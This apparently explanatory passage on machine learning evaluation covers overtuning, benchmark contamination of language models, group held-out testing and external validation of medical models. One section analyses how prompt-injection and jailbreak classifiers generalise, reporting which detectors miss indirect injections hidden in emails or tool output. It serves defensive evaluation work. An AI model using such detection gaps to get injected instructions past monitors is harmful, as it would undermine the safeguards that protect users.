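Bayesian optimisation, an adaptive search that uses the results so far to choose the next configuration, did better than the coin-flip example might suggest. It led to overtuning slightly more often than random search, but the losses were smaller, and the configurations chosen by one of the two programs tested did slightly better on the test data. Earlier studies had mixed results on whether more trials inflate the score further. Schneider and colleagues cite one that found no significant link on 17 datasets and another that found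 one for Bayesian optimisation on 64 datasets.

A team can overtune and still end up with a better model than it would have had without tuning, so these problems aren't a reason to avoid tuning. Schneider and colleagues give the example of one team that tries a single configuration, with a true error of 35%, and another that tries ten and chooses one with a true error of 22%, passing over one with 20%. Only the second team has overtuned, but its model is much better.

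### Test sets that everybody tunes to

Tuning accumulates across teams on a public benchmark, since each team starts from methods that already scored well. *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026) cites an extreme case from the ARC Prize, a contest in abstract reasoning puzzles. By 2024, its organisers had reported about 10,000 scores on the same 100 private tasks. The union bound on score inflation for those numbers is 25 points, even without adaptive tuning.

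The measured damage from this kind of reuse has usually been much smaller. The best-known evidence comes from 2019, when Recht and colleagues rebuilt the test sets for ImageNet and CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny pictures in ten classes.

| | Original test | Rebuilt test | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, best model | 98.4% | 95.5% | 2.9 |
| CIFAR-10, random features (an older method) | 85.6% | 73.1% | 12.5 |
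| ImageNet, best model | 82.9% | 72.2% | 10.7 |
| ImageNet, AlexNet (2012) | 56.5% | 44.0% | 12.5 |

The models ranked in almost the same order on the new tests, and the gaps between them widened. Each extra point on the original test went with 1.7 extra points on the new CIFAR-10 test and 1.1 on the new ImageNet test.

Recht and colleagues offer a simple model of how a test can become harder without changing the order. Each classifier has a skill s and each image a difficulty τ, and the classifier is right with probability Φ(s − τ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the difficulties are normally distributed with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the classifier's accuracy is

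Φ((s − μ) / √(σ² + 1)).

Making the images harder on average raises μ, which lowers Φ⁻¹(accuracy) by the same amount for every classifier. The two CIFAR-10 models in the table fit this closely, as Φ⁻¹(accuracy) fell by 0.45 for each. The best model lost fewer percentage points mainly because its accuracy was already close to 100%. Its small loss is therefore weaker evidence against overfitting than it appears, although there is still no sign that the most heavily tuned models lost more. On ImageNet, Φ⁻¹(accuracy) fell by 0.36 for the best model and 0.31 for AlexNet, a difference barely larger than the margin of error.

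An accuracy loss that affected all models equally would not show up in this comparison. Recht and colleagues acknowledge that any tuning on a test set might cause a roughly constant loss, and that ruling this out would require new images from exactly the same distribution.

Their own images did not meet that condition. They had paid crowd workers to pick the pictures that matched each class, and an image's selection frequency was the share of workers who picked it. Accuracy was on average 2.1 points higher than on the original ImageNet test when the new test used the most frequently picked images, but 11.8 points lower on the version meant to match the original. All the images in both versions had correct labels.

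Matching the frequencies was difficult because each estimate came from a small number of workers, so some images got in because their estimates happened to be too high. This is the same selection overfitting that occurs when choosing between models. After measuring the frequencies again and correcting for the bias, *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* left only 3.6 ± 1.5 points of the 11.7-point drop unexplained.

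Kaggle, a website that hosts machine learning competitions, provides a cleaner test. During a contest, participants see their scores and a public ranking based on one part of the test data. The final ranking uses another part, which Kaggle keeps private. When both parts come from the same source, a shift in the data can't explain the difference between the two scores. Rebecca Roelofs and colleagues compared these scores in a 2019 study. According to *Rip van Winkle's Razor* (2021), the study covered a hundred competitions and found little evidence of substantial overfitting. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025) adds that the public ranking predicted the private one remarkably well, and describes this as surprising.

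One exception is a contest on finding signs of the Higgs boson in particle physics data, which had close to 2,000 participants. The leader on the public ranking finished eighth. According to *Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* (2020), the team said it had adjusted its parameters semi-automatically to raise the public score. *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025) shows further contests with large gaps and concludes that participants can easily overfit the public ranking. But it picked those contests because their gaps were the largest, so they are weak evidence about the typical contest.

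Similarity between models probably explains part of this resilience. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) found that modern image classifiers make very similar predictions, and showed in theory and in experiments that this similarity lets a test set withstand more reuse. Higher accuracy also helps, because it leaves less room for chance to affect the score. Recht and colleagues suggest that standard training methods can produce only a limited range of models, however many settings a team tries.

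Large test sets also help, which makes ImageNet a poor comparison for fraud detection. ImageNet researchers compare models on 50,000 images, while a bank may have 100 confirmed frauds in its validation set. That is closer to the small datasets on which Schneider and colleagues found the most overtuning.

### Language models that have seen the test

Language models' scores can also be inflated because developers train them on huge collections of text that may include the test questions. In 2024, Hugh Zhang and colleagues wrote GSM1k, a new set of school arithmetic problems in the style of the popular benchmark GSM8K. Several families of models did clearly worse on the new problems than on GSM8K, while the leading models of the time showed little drop in score.

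Picking the highest-scoring variant also happens on public rankings of language models. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), by Shivalika Singh and colleagues, examined Chatbot Arena, where visitors vote for the better of two anonymous answers. It found that some companies had tested many variants in private and published only the best result. Meta had tested 27 before releasing Llama 4. If 27 variants were equally good and their errors independent, the highest score would on average be about two standard errors too high.

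The most direct evidence of leaked test questions comes from *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026), which examined four base models, meaning models trained to continue text but not further trained as assistants. The researchers gave each model a few solved examples and one question from a benchmark, then let it keep writing after its answer. Some models then wrote other questions from the same test set, with the correct answers. They counted a question as leaked only if it was absent from the input and the model reproduced it in full, including the reference answer.

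ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, from the Chinese company Baidu, reproduced 96% of the programming problems in HumanEval, 85% of the science questions in OpenBookQA and 80% of GSM8K. In one case, it copied a typo. The researchers then recalculated the average score over 20 benchmarks, counting every leaked question as wrong.

| Base model | Original average | Leaked questions marked wrong |
|---|---|---|
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash | 85.2 | 68.6 |
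| MiMo-V2.5 | 80.0 | 75.0 |
| Hy3-preview | 79.9 | 78.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 78.0 | 76.5 |

ERNIE falls from first place to last. But this adjustment overstates the inflation, because a model may also be able to solve a question it has memorised. A milder calculation from the published figures leaves out the leaked questions. ERNIE answered about 97% of the remaining OpenBookQA questions correctly, compared with 98.6% of the whole set. On GSM8K it solved about 86.5% of the remaining problems, compared with 91.2% overall. That suggests its GSM8K score was inflated by about 5 points, whereas the adjustment lowers it by 74. The 5-point estimate may be too low, since ERNIE could have seen questions that it did not recite.

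The same paper reports signs of leaked test material in a finished assistant. Terminal-Bench gives coding agents a task and grades the result with hidden tests. One task asks for a harmony in the style of Bach and doesn't mention vocal ranges, but the hidden test checks them. When asked to list its instructions, Kimi K3.1 Pro gave all four ranges that the test uses. While solving tasks normally, it stated hidden rules in 9 of 63 tasks, compared with 1 of 63 for the earlier Kimi K3. These counts rely on an automatic judge.

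Kimi K3.1 Pro also solved 83.8% of 89 programming tasks, but only 68.0% after other researchers changed the requirements or the starting code. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash fell from 75.8% to 62.5%. The changes may have made the tasks harder, so we can't attribute the drops to memorisation alone. Kimi K3.1 Pro still scored higher than DeepSeek V4.1 Flash.

Keeping the test questions secret solves only part of the problem. Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026), in *Benchmark Contamination*, distinguish five ways in which information about the answers can reach a language model:

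- **Direct:** the training data contain the test questions.
- **Derivative:** the training data contain the documents from which somebody wrote the questions.
- **Temporal:** the training data contain the outcome that the model is supposed to predict.
- **Distributional:** the questions are new, but follow a pattern that is very common in the training data.
- **Acquired:** the model finds the answers during the test, for example on the web or in a forgotten file.

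A private test set prevents only direct contamination. If a hospital bases secret test questions on published case reports, the model may have read those reports. Acquired contamination depends on the individual test run, so a benchmark's makers cannot rule it out for later users.

Angulo and colleagues had two people check 41 documents that report or discuss benchmark scores. None addressed all five types. The two checkers often disagreed about when a category applied, so the survey's more detailed results are unreliable.

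A team that uses a language model to detect fraud or malicious prompts should be wary of public benchmarks, because the model may have been trained on them. The team's own unpublished cases are safer, at least against direct contamination.

A high benchmark score doesn't guarantee useful performance either. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one index. It also tested six models, including Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, on tasks from its own work and judged the results by the standard it expects of employees. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six met that standard, not even the two at the top of the index.

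Tuning to benchmarks only partly explains this. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) list training to the benchmark as one reason why scores differ from performance on real work. They also point out that benchmarks favour tasks that are easy to grade, whereas their own tasks require models to gather context and use judgment. That difference belongs to the shift term. In an earlier round, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with an average score of 65%, but Epoch would have rejected or asked for changes to every one of those results if a person had submitted it.

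### Safeguards

Some of the following methods prevent selection overfitting from distorting the final estimate, and others make overtuning less likely.

**Nested cross-validation** tests the whole tuning procedure on data that played no part in it.

1. Divide the data into five parts and set one aside.
2. Run the complete search on the other four parts, comparing configurations by ordinary cross-validation within them.
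3. Train the winning configuration on those four parts and score it once on the part set aside.
4. Repeat this with each of the other parts set aside, and average the five scores.
5. Run the search once more on all the data to get the model for production.

The average estimates how well the procedure works, not how well any particular model does, because the five searches may choose five different configurations. With 100 configurations and five inner parts, the team has to train about 3,000 models instead of 500, with 2,500 in the five outer rounds and 500 in the final search. The method fails if somebody looks at the final average, changes the search and starts again, because that decision happens outside the loop.

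**Reshuffled splits** are meant to help a team choose a better model. Normally a team scores all its configurations on the same validation set, so a quirk of that set can favour the wrong kind of model throughout the search. With reshuffling, the team draws a new random split for each configuration, so no single set affects the whole search.

Across all the conditions that Schneider and colleagues analysed, reshuffling made overtuning slightly more likely. When the team used a single validation set and tuned for AUC, reshuffling reduced the odds of overtuning by 23% and led to better choices, but it also inflated the winning score by another 5.5 points of AUC. The arithmetic at the start of this section helps to explain the extra inflation, because similar models have similar chance errors when they are scored on the same validation set, and those errors differ more when each model is scored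 on a separate set. A team that reshuffles therefore needs separate data to estimate the winner's performance.

**A sealed test set** is the simplest way to get that estimate.

1. Set the cases aside before anyone explores the data or selects features.
2. Give the labels to somebody outside the team.
3. Write down the final model, the alarm threshold and the metric.
4. Score the model once and report the result, whatever it is.
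5. Treat the set as validation data from then on.

The set needs enough positive cases, which means about 385 frauds to measure a recall of 80% to within four points at 95% confidence.

Using a sealed test set once to choose between two finalists does limited harm. If the two are equally good and a team reports the better score on 100 fraud cases, the reported recall will on average be about two points too high. The greater risk comes when the team returns to tuning after a disappointing result and then tests the next version on the same set. Researchers still make this mistake. *Winning by Peeking* (2026) reports that selection on the test set inflates comparisons between programs that build and tune models automatically.

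Taking more data away from tuning can also make the model worse. Schneider and colleagues cite Lévesque's (2018) study of 118 datasets, in which holding out an additional set to choose the final configuration had this effect. Lévesque used that set for selection, not for a final estimate, but the trade-off is the same when data are scarce.

**The Ladder** (Blum and Hardt, 2015) protects a test set that many people want to use repeatedly. It addresses a weakness of competitions like Kaggle's, where a private portion of the test set keeps the final ranking reliable but the public scores can still become inflated. The organiser keeps the labels on a server and chooses a step, such as one percentage point.

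1. A participant submits a set of answers, and the server calculates the score without showing it.
2. If the score beats the participant's previous best by more than the step, the server shows the new score, rounded to the nearest step.
3. Otherwise, the server shows the previous best again.

The method works by revealing very little information. In the coin-flip attack, the participant needed to know whether each of 100 submissions had scored above or below 50%. Among 100 random submissions, only about five on average would set a new record, and some of those would not clear the step. The participant would learn almost nothing about the others, and so could not build the winning vote.

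*Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) reports a vulnerability in the Ladder that allows severe overfitting of the ranking when the test set is small. Fraud teams with few confirmed cases should therefore not rely on the Ladder alone.

Researchers may already follow a similar rule without intending to, by building only on methods that clearly beat the previous record. Most of the small differences in score that come from luck would then never influence later work. Recht and colleagues mention this as a possible reason why ImageNet held up so well.

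**The reusable holdout**, which Google Research described in 2015, also lets a team ask many questions about a holdout set, the hidden data that the server keeps. For each question, it compares the result on the training data with the result on the holdout set.

1. The team submits a model, and the server scores it on both sets.
2. If the two scores are close, the server returns the training score, which tells the team almost nothing new about the holdout cases.
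3. If they differ by more than a threshold, the server returns the holdout score with some random noise added.
4. Each answer of the second kind uses up part of a fixed budget, and the server stops answering when the budget runs out.

Suppose the threshold is two points. If a model scores 92% on the training data and 91.5% on the holdout set, the server reports 92%. If a model scores 92% and 86%, the server reports a figure near 86%, and the team can see that the model has overfitted. The server also adds a little noise to the threshold so that the team cannot work out the exact holdout score by submitting slightly different models.

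None of these safeguards corrects for distribution shift, because the hidden cases normally come from the same source as the validation cases. The gift card rule from the earlier example would still score well under all five.

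## Testing on sources, sites and periods the model has never seen

The bank would have needed payments from another bank, or from the months after the scam ended, to expose the gift card rule. A team can approximate this test with data it already has by holding out a whole group of cases instead of random rows. The group can be all the cases from one hospital, customer, source dataset or month.

### How to hold out a group

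A random split puts most of each hospital's cases in the training set and the rest in the test set, so a rule that relies on recognising the hospital works on both. Holding out whole hospitals prevents this, because the test cases then come from hospitals that were not in the training set.

1. Record which group each case belongs to.
2. Remove copies of the same case that appear in more than one group.
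3. Set one group aside. Scale the features, train the model and choose the alarm threshold without it.
4. Score the model on that group.
5. Repeat with every other group, and report each result separately.

A team that picks its model by these results needs yet another group for the final estimate.

The right group to hold out depends on what will change in production.

| Expected change | What to hold out |
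|---|---|
| The model moves to new hospitals or customers | Whole hospitals or customers |
| The model stays where it is and time passes | The most recent months |
| New kinds of attack appear | Every case of one kind |
| Inputs arrive from sources unlike those in the benchmark | Whole source datasets |

*Bridging the Artificial Intelligence Translation Gap in Perioperative Pulmonary and Respiratory Complications*, a 2026 review, similarly advises that if a hospital builds a model only for its own patients, data from a later period at the same hospital are a suitable test. The review recommends following this test with a silent trial, in which the model scores patients in real time but nobody sees the scores. Tests at other hospitals become important when the model will be used there.

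### Leaving out one dataset at a time

In *When Benchmarks Lie*, the study of prompt classifiers from the first section, Max Fomin of the security company Zenity applies this method to whole datasets. He combined 18 public datasets containing about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious. Some ask for harmful content, some try to make a language model break its rules or reveal a password, and the rest are ordinary questions and emails. Fomin merged the smallest dataset into a similar one, which left 17 groups to hold out.

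Fomin compared cross-validation with leave-one-dataset-out (LODO) testing on four language models. The main classifiers were logistic regressions that work on activations, the numbers a language model computes internally while it processes a prompt.

| Language model | AUC, cross-validation | AUC, LODO |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 27B | 0.999 | 0.920 |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 0.996 | 0.912 |
| Qwen 3.5, 4B | 0.998 | 0.845 |
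| Qwen 3.5, 2B | 0.998 | 0.829 |

The gap is 8.0 to 16.5 points. Most of the difference between the models is also hard to see in the cross-validation scores. The four scores are within 0.003 of each other, and Llama, which ranks second under LODO, ranks last under cross-validation. The LODO scores for Gemma and Qwen may be slightly too high, because Fomin used LODO accuracy to choose which layer of those networks to read.

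Six of the datasets come with an official test set, so Fomin could compare two kinds of unseen prompt. The first column below shows results when the classifier had trained on other prompts from the same dataset, and the second shows results when it had not trained on that dataset at all. The figures are for Llama, and the two columns use different samples of prompts.

| Dataset | Accuracy, official test set | Accuracy, LODO |
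|---|---|---|
| jayavibhav | 94.5% | 69.1% |
| mosscap | 99.5% | 79.4% |
| qualifire | 95.8% | 77.8% |
| enron | 99.2% | 82.6% |
| deepset | 80.2% | 77.7% |
| safeguard | 97.9% | 96.7% |

The Enron dataset consists of harmless business emails, so every error there is a false alarm. A company that relied on the official test set would expect false alarms on 0.8% of such emails, but the classifier that had never seen this collection flagged 17.4%.

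A classifier's average score over datasets is also a poor predictor of its score on any one of them. The InjecAgent dataset contains malicious instructions hidden in the output of software tools. When Fomin held it out of training, the Llama classifier detected 98.9% of its prompts, and the smaller Qwen classifier detected none.

### Why single-class datasets make the source a perfect shortcut

Suppose a benchmark has only two sources, one of harmless emails and one of malicious chat messages. A classifier that only recognizes the layout of an email would score 100% on any random split, because the format predicts the label perfectly. In production, it would pass every malicious email.

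In Fomin's benchmark, six of the 17 datasets are entirely malicious and five are entirely harmless. A program that ignored the text of each prompt and ranked it by the share of malicious prompts in its dataset would have an AUC of about 0.97, based on a rough calculation from the published dataset sizes and proportions. That is higher than any of the four classifiers achieved on unseen datasets.

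Fomin trained another classifier to identify the source dataset from the raw activations. It was right 89% of the time, compared with about 6% for random guessing.

The gap remains even without the single-class datasets. Half of the jayavibhav prompts are malicious, and accuracy there still fell by 25 points. Fomin reports an average gap of 12.5 points over five datasets that contain both classes. Adding a sixth, BIPIA, which is 95% malicious, raises the reported average to 41.1 points. That figure cannot describe the main Llama classifier, because it would require accuracy on BIPIA to fall by about 91 points, and the classifier still got 63% of BIPIA right.

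Duplicate prompts are a smaller problem. Fomin found that 10.5% of the prompts have exact copies in another dataset, all of them harmless prompts shared between harmless datasets. Leave-one-dataset-out (LODO) testing holds out one dataset but leaves the copies in the others, although *When Benchmarks Lie* says LODO eliminates this leak. The copies probably make the LODO results for harmless prompts a little too good, so the duplicate search belongs before the split.

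Holding out one dataset may also be too easy a test if a similar dataset stays in training. Two of the datasets contain direct requests for harmful content. Accuracy on them was 71.1% when Fomin held out one dataset at a time and 44.6% when training excluded their whole category. Across the other attack categories, the two methods differed by about one percentage point or less. A firm worried about entirely new kinds of misuse should plan for the lower figure.

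### Measuring which features depend on one dataset

To find out what the classifiers had learned, Fomin used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that translates activations into a long list of features. Only a few are active at a time, and researchers hope that each stands for one recognisable concept. A classifier trained on these features gives each a weight. Let w_j be the weight of feature j when the classifier trains on all the data, and w_j^(−i) its weight when dataset i is missing. The feature's *retention* is

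r_j = min over i of w_j^(−i) / w_j.

Suppose a feature has a weight of 2.0 in the full classifier. Its weight is 1.9 without dataset A, 2.1 without B and 0.3 without C. The ratios to the full weight are 0.95, 1.05 and 0.15, so its retention is the lowest of these, 0.15. Nearly all of the feature's influence came from dataset C. A negative retention would mean that the feature became evidence for the other class when a dataset was removed.

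Fomin calls a feature a shortcut if its retention is below 0.5. By that rule, 14 of the 50 features with the largest weights were shortcuts on Llama (28%) and 22 of 50 on Gemma (44%). The Llama rate is 14% with a cut-off of 0.3 and 56% with a cut-off of 0.7. At the original cut-off, it rises to 43% when the analysis covers the top 200 features.

Simply comparing how often each feature fires on harmless and malicious prompts would have missed some of these. Of the 14 features on Llama, eight fire about equally often on both, which already makes them suspicious. The other six fire much more often on malicious prompts and look like good evidence until the dataset that supplied the link is removed. One of them kept only 3% of its weight without the jayavibhav dataset.

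But low retention doesn't prove that a feature is spurious. Mosscap accounts for six of the flagged features, more than any other dataset, and it supplies almost all the attempts to extract a password. A feature that detects such attempts would lose weight without mosscap because the classifier would have almost no examples to learn from. A feature that detects only the system message included in every mosscap prompt would lose weight too. Someone has to inspect the feature to tell the two cases apart.

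Removing all 14 features hardly changed the average AUC on the datasets with both classes, which went from 0.867 to 0.866. (Fomin calls this the pooled AUC in the main text, but the appendix shows that it is an average over datasets.) Other features carry much of the same information, and the classifier uses them instead. Fomin therefore doesn't claim that the flagged features cause the gap.

### Seven repairs that did not close the gap

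Fomin also tried seven standard ways to make a classifier less dependent on its sources, six on Llama and one on Gemma.

| Repair | Change in LODO accuracy, in points |
|---|---|
| Train against a second network that tries to identify the dataset | +0.4 |
| Delete the 16 directions in the activations that best identify the dataset | −1.75 |
| Give small datasets more weight, in inverse proportion to size | −1.0 |
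| The same, in inverse proportion to the square root of size | −0.5 |
| Give each category of attack equal weight | −0.8 |
| Give both classes equal weight | 0.0 to −0.1 |
| Set the 22 flagged features to zero | +0.7 |

These changes are measured in accuracy and the headline gap in AUC, so one can't be subtracted from the other. But none of the changes comes close to making up for the accuracy losses of 16 to 25 points on four of the datasets above. Fomin's search for good settings was limited, and a more careful version of the first repair might do better.

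The second repair is the most informative because it suggests that the information that identifies the dataset overlaps with the information that identifies an attack. Deleting 16 random directions made almost no difference, so the overall loss of 1.75 points came from the particular directions that the repair deleted. Accuracy changed much more on some datasets, rising by 21 points on one collection of malicious emails and falling by 34 on InjecAgent.

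### What a pooled AUC can show

Fomin calculated the LODO AUCs of 0.829 to 0.920 by pooling the scores of all the held-out prompts. But each dataset's scores came from a different classifier, the one trained without that dataset.

Pooling scores from classifiers that were each tested on a different held-out dataset can make a good method look bad. Suppose the classifier trained without dataset A gives A's malicious prompt 0.9 and its harmless one 0.6, while the classifier trained without dataset B gives B's malicious prompt 0.4 and its harmless one 0.1. Each ranks the malicious prompt above the harmless one, so each has an AUC of 1. In the pooled list, B's malicious prompt scores lower than A's harmless one, and the AUC falls to 0.75.

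Pooling datasets can also inflate the AUC. On BIPIA alone the AUC is 0.655, not much better than chance, while the pooled figure is 0.912. An AUC compares pairs of one malicious and one harmless prompt. Based on the published dataset sizes, only about 2% of the pairs in the pooled data come from the same dataset. The other 98% compare the outputs of two different classifiers on prompts from different sources.

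Cross-validation also pools several classifiers, but they train on nearly the same mix of data, so their scores are comparable. Part of the 8.4-point gap on Llama may therefore come from differences in score scale between classifiers. The pooled AUC is a useful warning that something changes on unseen sources, but it does not measure the performance of any single classifier that a firm could install.

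Results for each dataset are more useful, and they should include the threshold. The threshold that gave the best F1 ranged from 0.01 on two datasets to 0.73 on jayavibhav. Using the default of 0.5 instead of the best threshold lowered F1 on BIPIA by 17 points. A firm cannot know the best threshold for a new source until it has labelled some prompts from that source.

### Detectors already in use

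Fomin ran several available detectors on the same prompts, and the results show why a detection rate alone is a poor measure of a detector. A detector from the company Deepset caught 99.8% of the harmful requests but also flagged 82.4% of harmless prompts. One from ProtectAI flagged 4.2% of harmless prompts but caught only 8% of indirect injections, which are instructions hidden in material the model has to read, such as an email.

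The best detector also depended on the kind of attack. Meta's LlamaGuard flagged 3.0% of harmless prompts. Fomin's Llama classifier, with its threshold set to match that rate, caught 60% of indirect injections, compared with 27% for LlamaGuard. LlamaGuard did better on direct requests for harmful content, catching 97% compared with 64% for Fomin's classifier.

When a detector is a language model with written instructions, the wording of those instructions can affect its results as much as the source of the test data. Fomin tested the same Llama model with four versions of its instructions. Depending on the version, the model caught 11% to 93% of indirect injections and falsely flagged 0.5% to 18.9% of harmless prompts. It caught 93% when told to act as a security analyst, but with those instructions it also flagged 91% of the harmless emails in BIPIA. Anyone who tested only on attacks would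 have chosen the only version with too many false alarms to use.

### X-ray models that recognised the hospital

The same problem appeared earlier in medicine. *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) used 158,323 chest X-rays from three US hospital systems. The labels marked pneumonia in 34.2% of the X-rays from Mount Sinai in New York, 1.2% of those from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and 1.0% of those from Indiana University.

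A program that sorted the combined X-rays from Mount Sinai and the NIH only by hospital had an AUC of 0.861. Neural networks can easily learn to identify the hospital. One that Zech and colleagues trained to do so was right for more than 99.9% of the X-rays from those two systems.

A pneumonia network trained on data from both hospitals reached an AUC of 0.931 on new patients from those hospitals and 0.815 on patients in Indiana. The Indiana test set had only 39 cases of pneumonia, so the true AUC there could plausibly be anywhere between 0.745 and 0.885, but even the top of that range is below 0.931.

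This comparison alone can't show that the hospital was the cause, because Indiana's patients and labels also differed. Zech and colleagues therefore ran an experiment that changed only the link between hospital and disease. Each sample had 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, and 5% of them had pneumonia. When the two hospitals had the same pneumonia rate, the network did about as well in Indiana as on its own test set. When one hospital's rate was roughly ten times the other's, the AUC rose on new patients from those two hospitals but not on patients from Indiana.

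During the pandemic, many teams built networks to detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, 2020) found that recent ones relied on confounding factors instead of signs of disease. The harm to patients was probably small. DeGrave told the University of Washington's Allen School (2021) that clinical use of such models was "rare or nonexistent", although several hospitals had installed at least one of them, perhaps only for research.

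### The Epic sepsis model

In 2018, Epic Systems, which sells software for hospital records, released a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of US hospitals installed it. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, a 2021 study by Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan, tested it on 38,455 hospital stays and found an AUC of 0.63. Epic's own fact sheet gave 0.76 to 0.83, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic’s widely used sepsis prediction model performs worse than claimed, research finds*.

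The model raised an alarm for 6,971 stays and caught 843 of 2,552 sepsis cases, a recall of 33% and a precision of 12%.

The change of hospital explains only part of the gap. Epic had defined sepsis by billing codes, while the Michigan researchers used clinical criteria, as one of them acknowledged in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. The model also used antibiotic orders as a predictor. Doctors order antibiotics once they suspect an infection, so some of the model's apparent predictive ability came from the doctors' own judgment. The Michigan team excluded scores generated after a clinician had intervened.

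Other hospitals got very different results from the same model. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) reports external AUCs from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83, as good as Epic had promised. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model did worse at hospitals where sepsis, cancer and having several illnesses at once were more common.

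In 2022, Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model, which each hospital system can train further on its own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested this version in live use on 227,091 visits to four hospital systems. To compare the hospital systems, the researchers set the threshold for each one so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases.

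| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Share of visits with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| Threshold for 60% recall | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Precision | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

The second version beat the first at every site, and its AUCs were in line with Epic's own measurements of 0.83 to 0.86. Copying one hospital's settings to another would still be a mistake. A threshold of 37 catches 60% of cases at Emory but would catch fewer in Michigan, where catching 60% requires a threshold of 14. MetroHealth has the highest AUC but lower precision than Oregon, mainly because sepsis is much rarer at MetroHealth.

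With so many patients, each AUC is accurate to within about 0.01. But a new hospital has only four earlier hospitals from which to predict its own AUC. If AUCs are normally distributed across hospitals and vary as these four do, a 95% prediction interval for a fifth hospital starts at about 0.71 and has no useful upper limit. More patients from the same four hospitals would not narrow it much.

All four systems had first trained the model on their own patients, so this was a test on a later period, not an unseen site. Wong and colleagues say they cannot tell how the model would perform without that local training. The figures also leave out patients who developed sepsis in their first hour before a blood count was available, because the model's scores are unreliable then. These patients made up 30% of sepsis cases in Michigan, and counting them as missed would reduce recall there from 60%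 to 42%.

The feedback described in the section on labels may also have affected the results. The alarms were live, and an alarm may lead a doctor to order the cultures and antibiotics that the researchers used to identify sepsis. The share of patients with sepsis did not change after the switch to the new version, which suggests the effect was small, but the old version had already been raising alarms.

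A silent trial avoids this problem. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) trained the second version on patients from early 2023 at Mass General Brigham, a group of hospitals in the Boston area. They then used it to score 198,494 visits between March and August 2024 without showing anyone the results.

| Definition of sepsis | Share of visits | AUC | Average precision |
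|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis-3, common in research | 2.9% | 0.89 | 0.24 |
| SEP-1, for reporting on hospital quality | 1.2% | 0.94 | 0.16 |
| Adult Sepsis Event, for public health statistics | 2.0% | 0.85 | 0.11 |

The model, patients and scores were the same in every row. Changing only the definition of sepsis moved the AUC by 9 points, about as much as changing the hospital did in the four-site study. Two hospitals that report different AUCs for this model may therefore differ only in how they define sepsis.

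The overall AUC of 0.89 for Sepsis-3 has the same weakness as a pooled AUC over datasets. Two thirds of the visits ended with the patient going home from the emergency department, and hardly any of these patients had sepsis. They are easy to tell apart from seriously ill patients, which raises the AUC. Among patients admitted from the emergency department, who made up three quarters of the sepsis cases, the AUC was 0.75. The overall AUC therefore overstates how much the model would help doctors with the patients for whom they need help most.

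### Other external tests from 2026

The size of the loss varies widely between medical models, even when the change of data looks similar.

| Prediction | AUC, original data | AUC, new sites |
|---|---|---|
| Death in neurological intensive care | 0.841 | 0.801 |
| Death of older colorectal cancer patients in intensive care | 0.825 | 0.615 |
| Health risk in pregnancy, from Asian data to Nigeria | 0.964 | 0.865 |
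| Death from lung cancer, four hospitals in Dhaka | 0.769 | 0.753 |

The first two models were both developed on the MIMIC-IV database and tested on eICU. One lost 4 points and the other 21, so the loss is not fixed for a given pair of databases. *Development and external validation of an interpretable machine learning model*, the source of the neurological result, also gives the model's precision on the new data as 30%, so most patients the model classed as high-risk survived. Yesil (2026) notes in *Colorectal Cancer ICU Risk Model Fails External Validation* that the cancer model's external sample was small, so the model's AUC on that sample is uncertain.

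*Asian AI models fail in Nigerian maternal care* (Yesil, 2026) summarises the Nigerian figures, which come from 382 records at three hospitals. The scores depended heavily on the training data. Models trained on one public source scored 0.920 in Nigeria, and models trained on another scored 0.816. The predicted probabilities worsened more than the ranking of patients by risk. The average gap between predicted and actual risk rose from 4.5 to 23.4 percentage points, which would matter to a clinic that treats everyone above a given risk.

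*Stage-driven mortality and clinical risk stratification among lung cancer patients* left each of four hospitals out of training in turn and tested the model on it, and the score fell by less than two points. The baseline score was measured on the same patients used for training, so this small drop includes ordinary overfitting as well as any effect of changing hospitals. However, all four hospitals are in one city, and the result may not hold elsewhere.

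Reviews of many studies mostly find moderate losses. *AI Models Miss Brain Metastases Too Often*, Yesil's summary of a review of 39 studies, reports that recall in telling two kinds of brain tumour apart fell from 88.9% in internal tests to 83.8% in external ones. In *Imaging-Based AI for Predicting Pathological Complete Response in Esophageal Cancer*, internal AUCs rose slightly between 2019 and 2026 while external ones declined. With only 16 external tests, that could be chance, but it would also happen if teams were getting better at fitting their own data. TechTarget reports that in a review of 22 external studies of Epic's products, no model had an average AUC above 0.79.

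### Malware and the passage of time

Attackers keep rewriting malware, and testing a detector at other sites cannot reproduce that change. *TESSERACT*, a 2019 paper by Feargus Pendlebury and colleagues, sets out three conditions for a realistic test. All the training programs must be older than all the test programs, the share of malware in the test must match the share found in practice, and the malicious and harmless programs within each period must come from the same dates.

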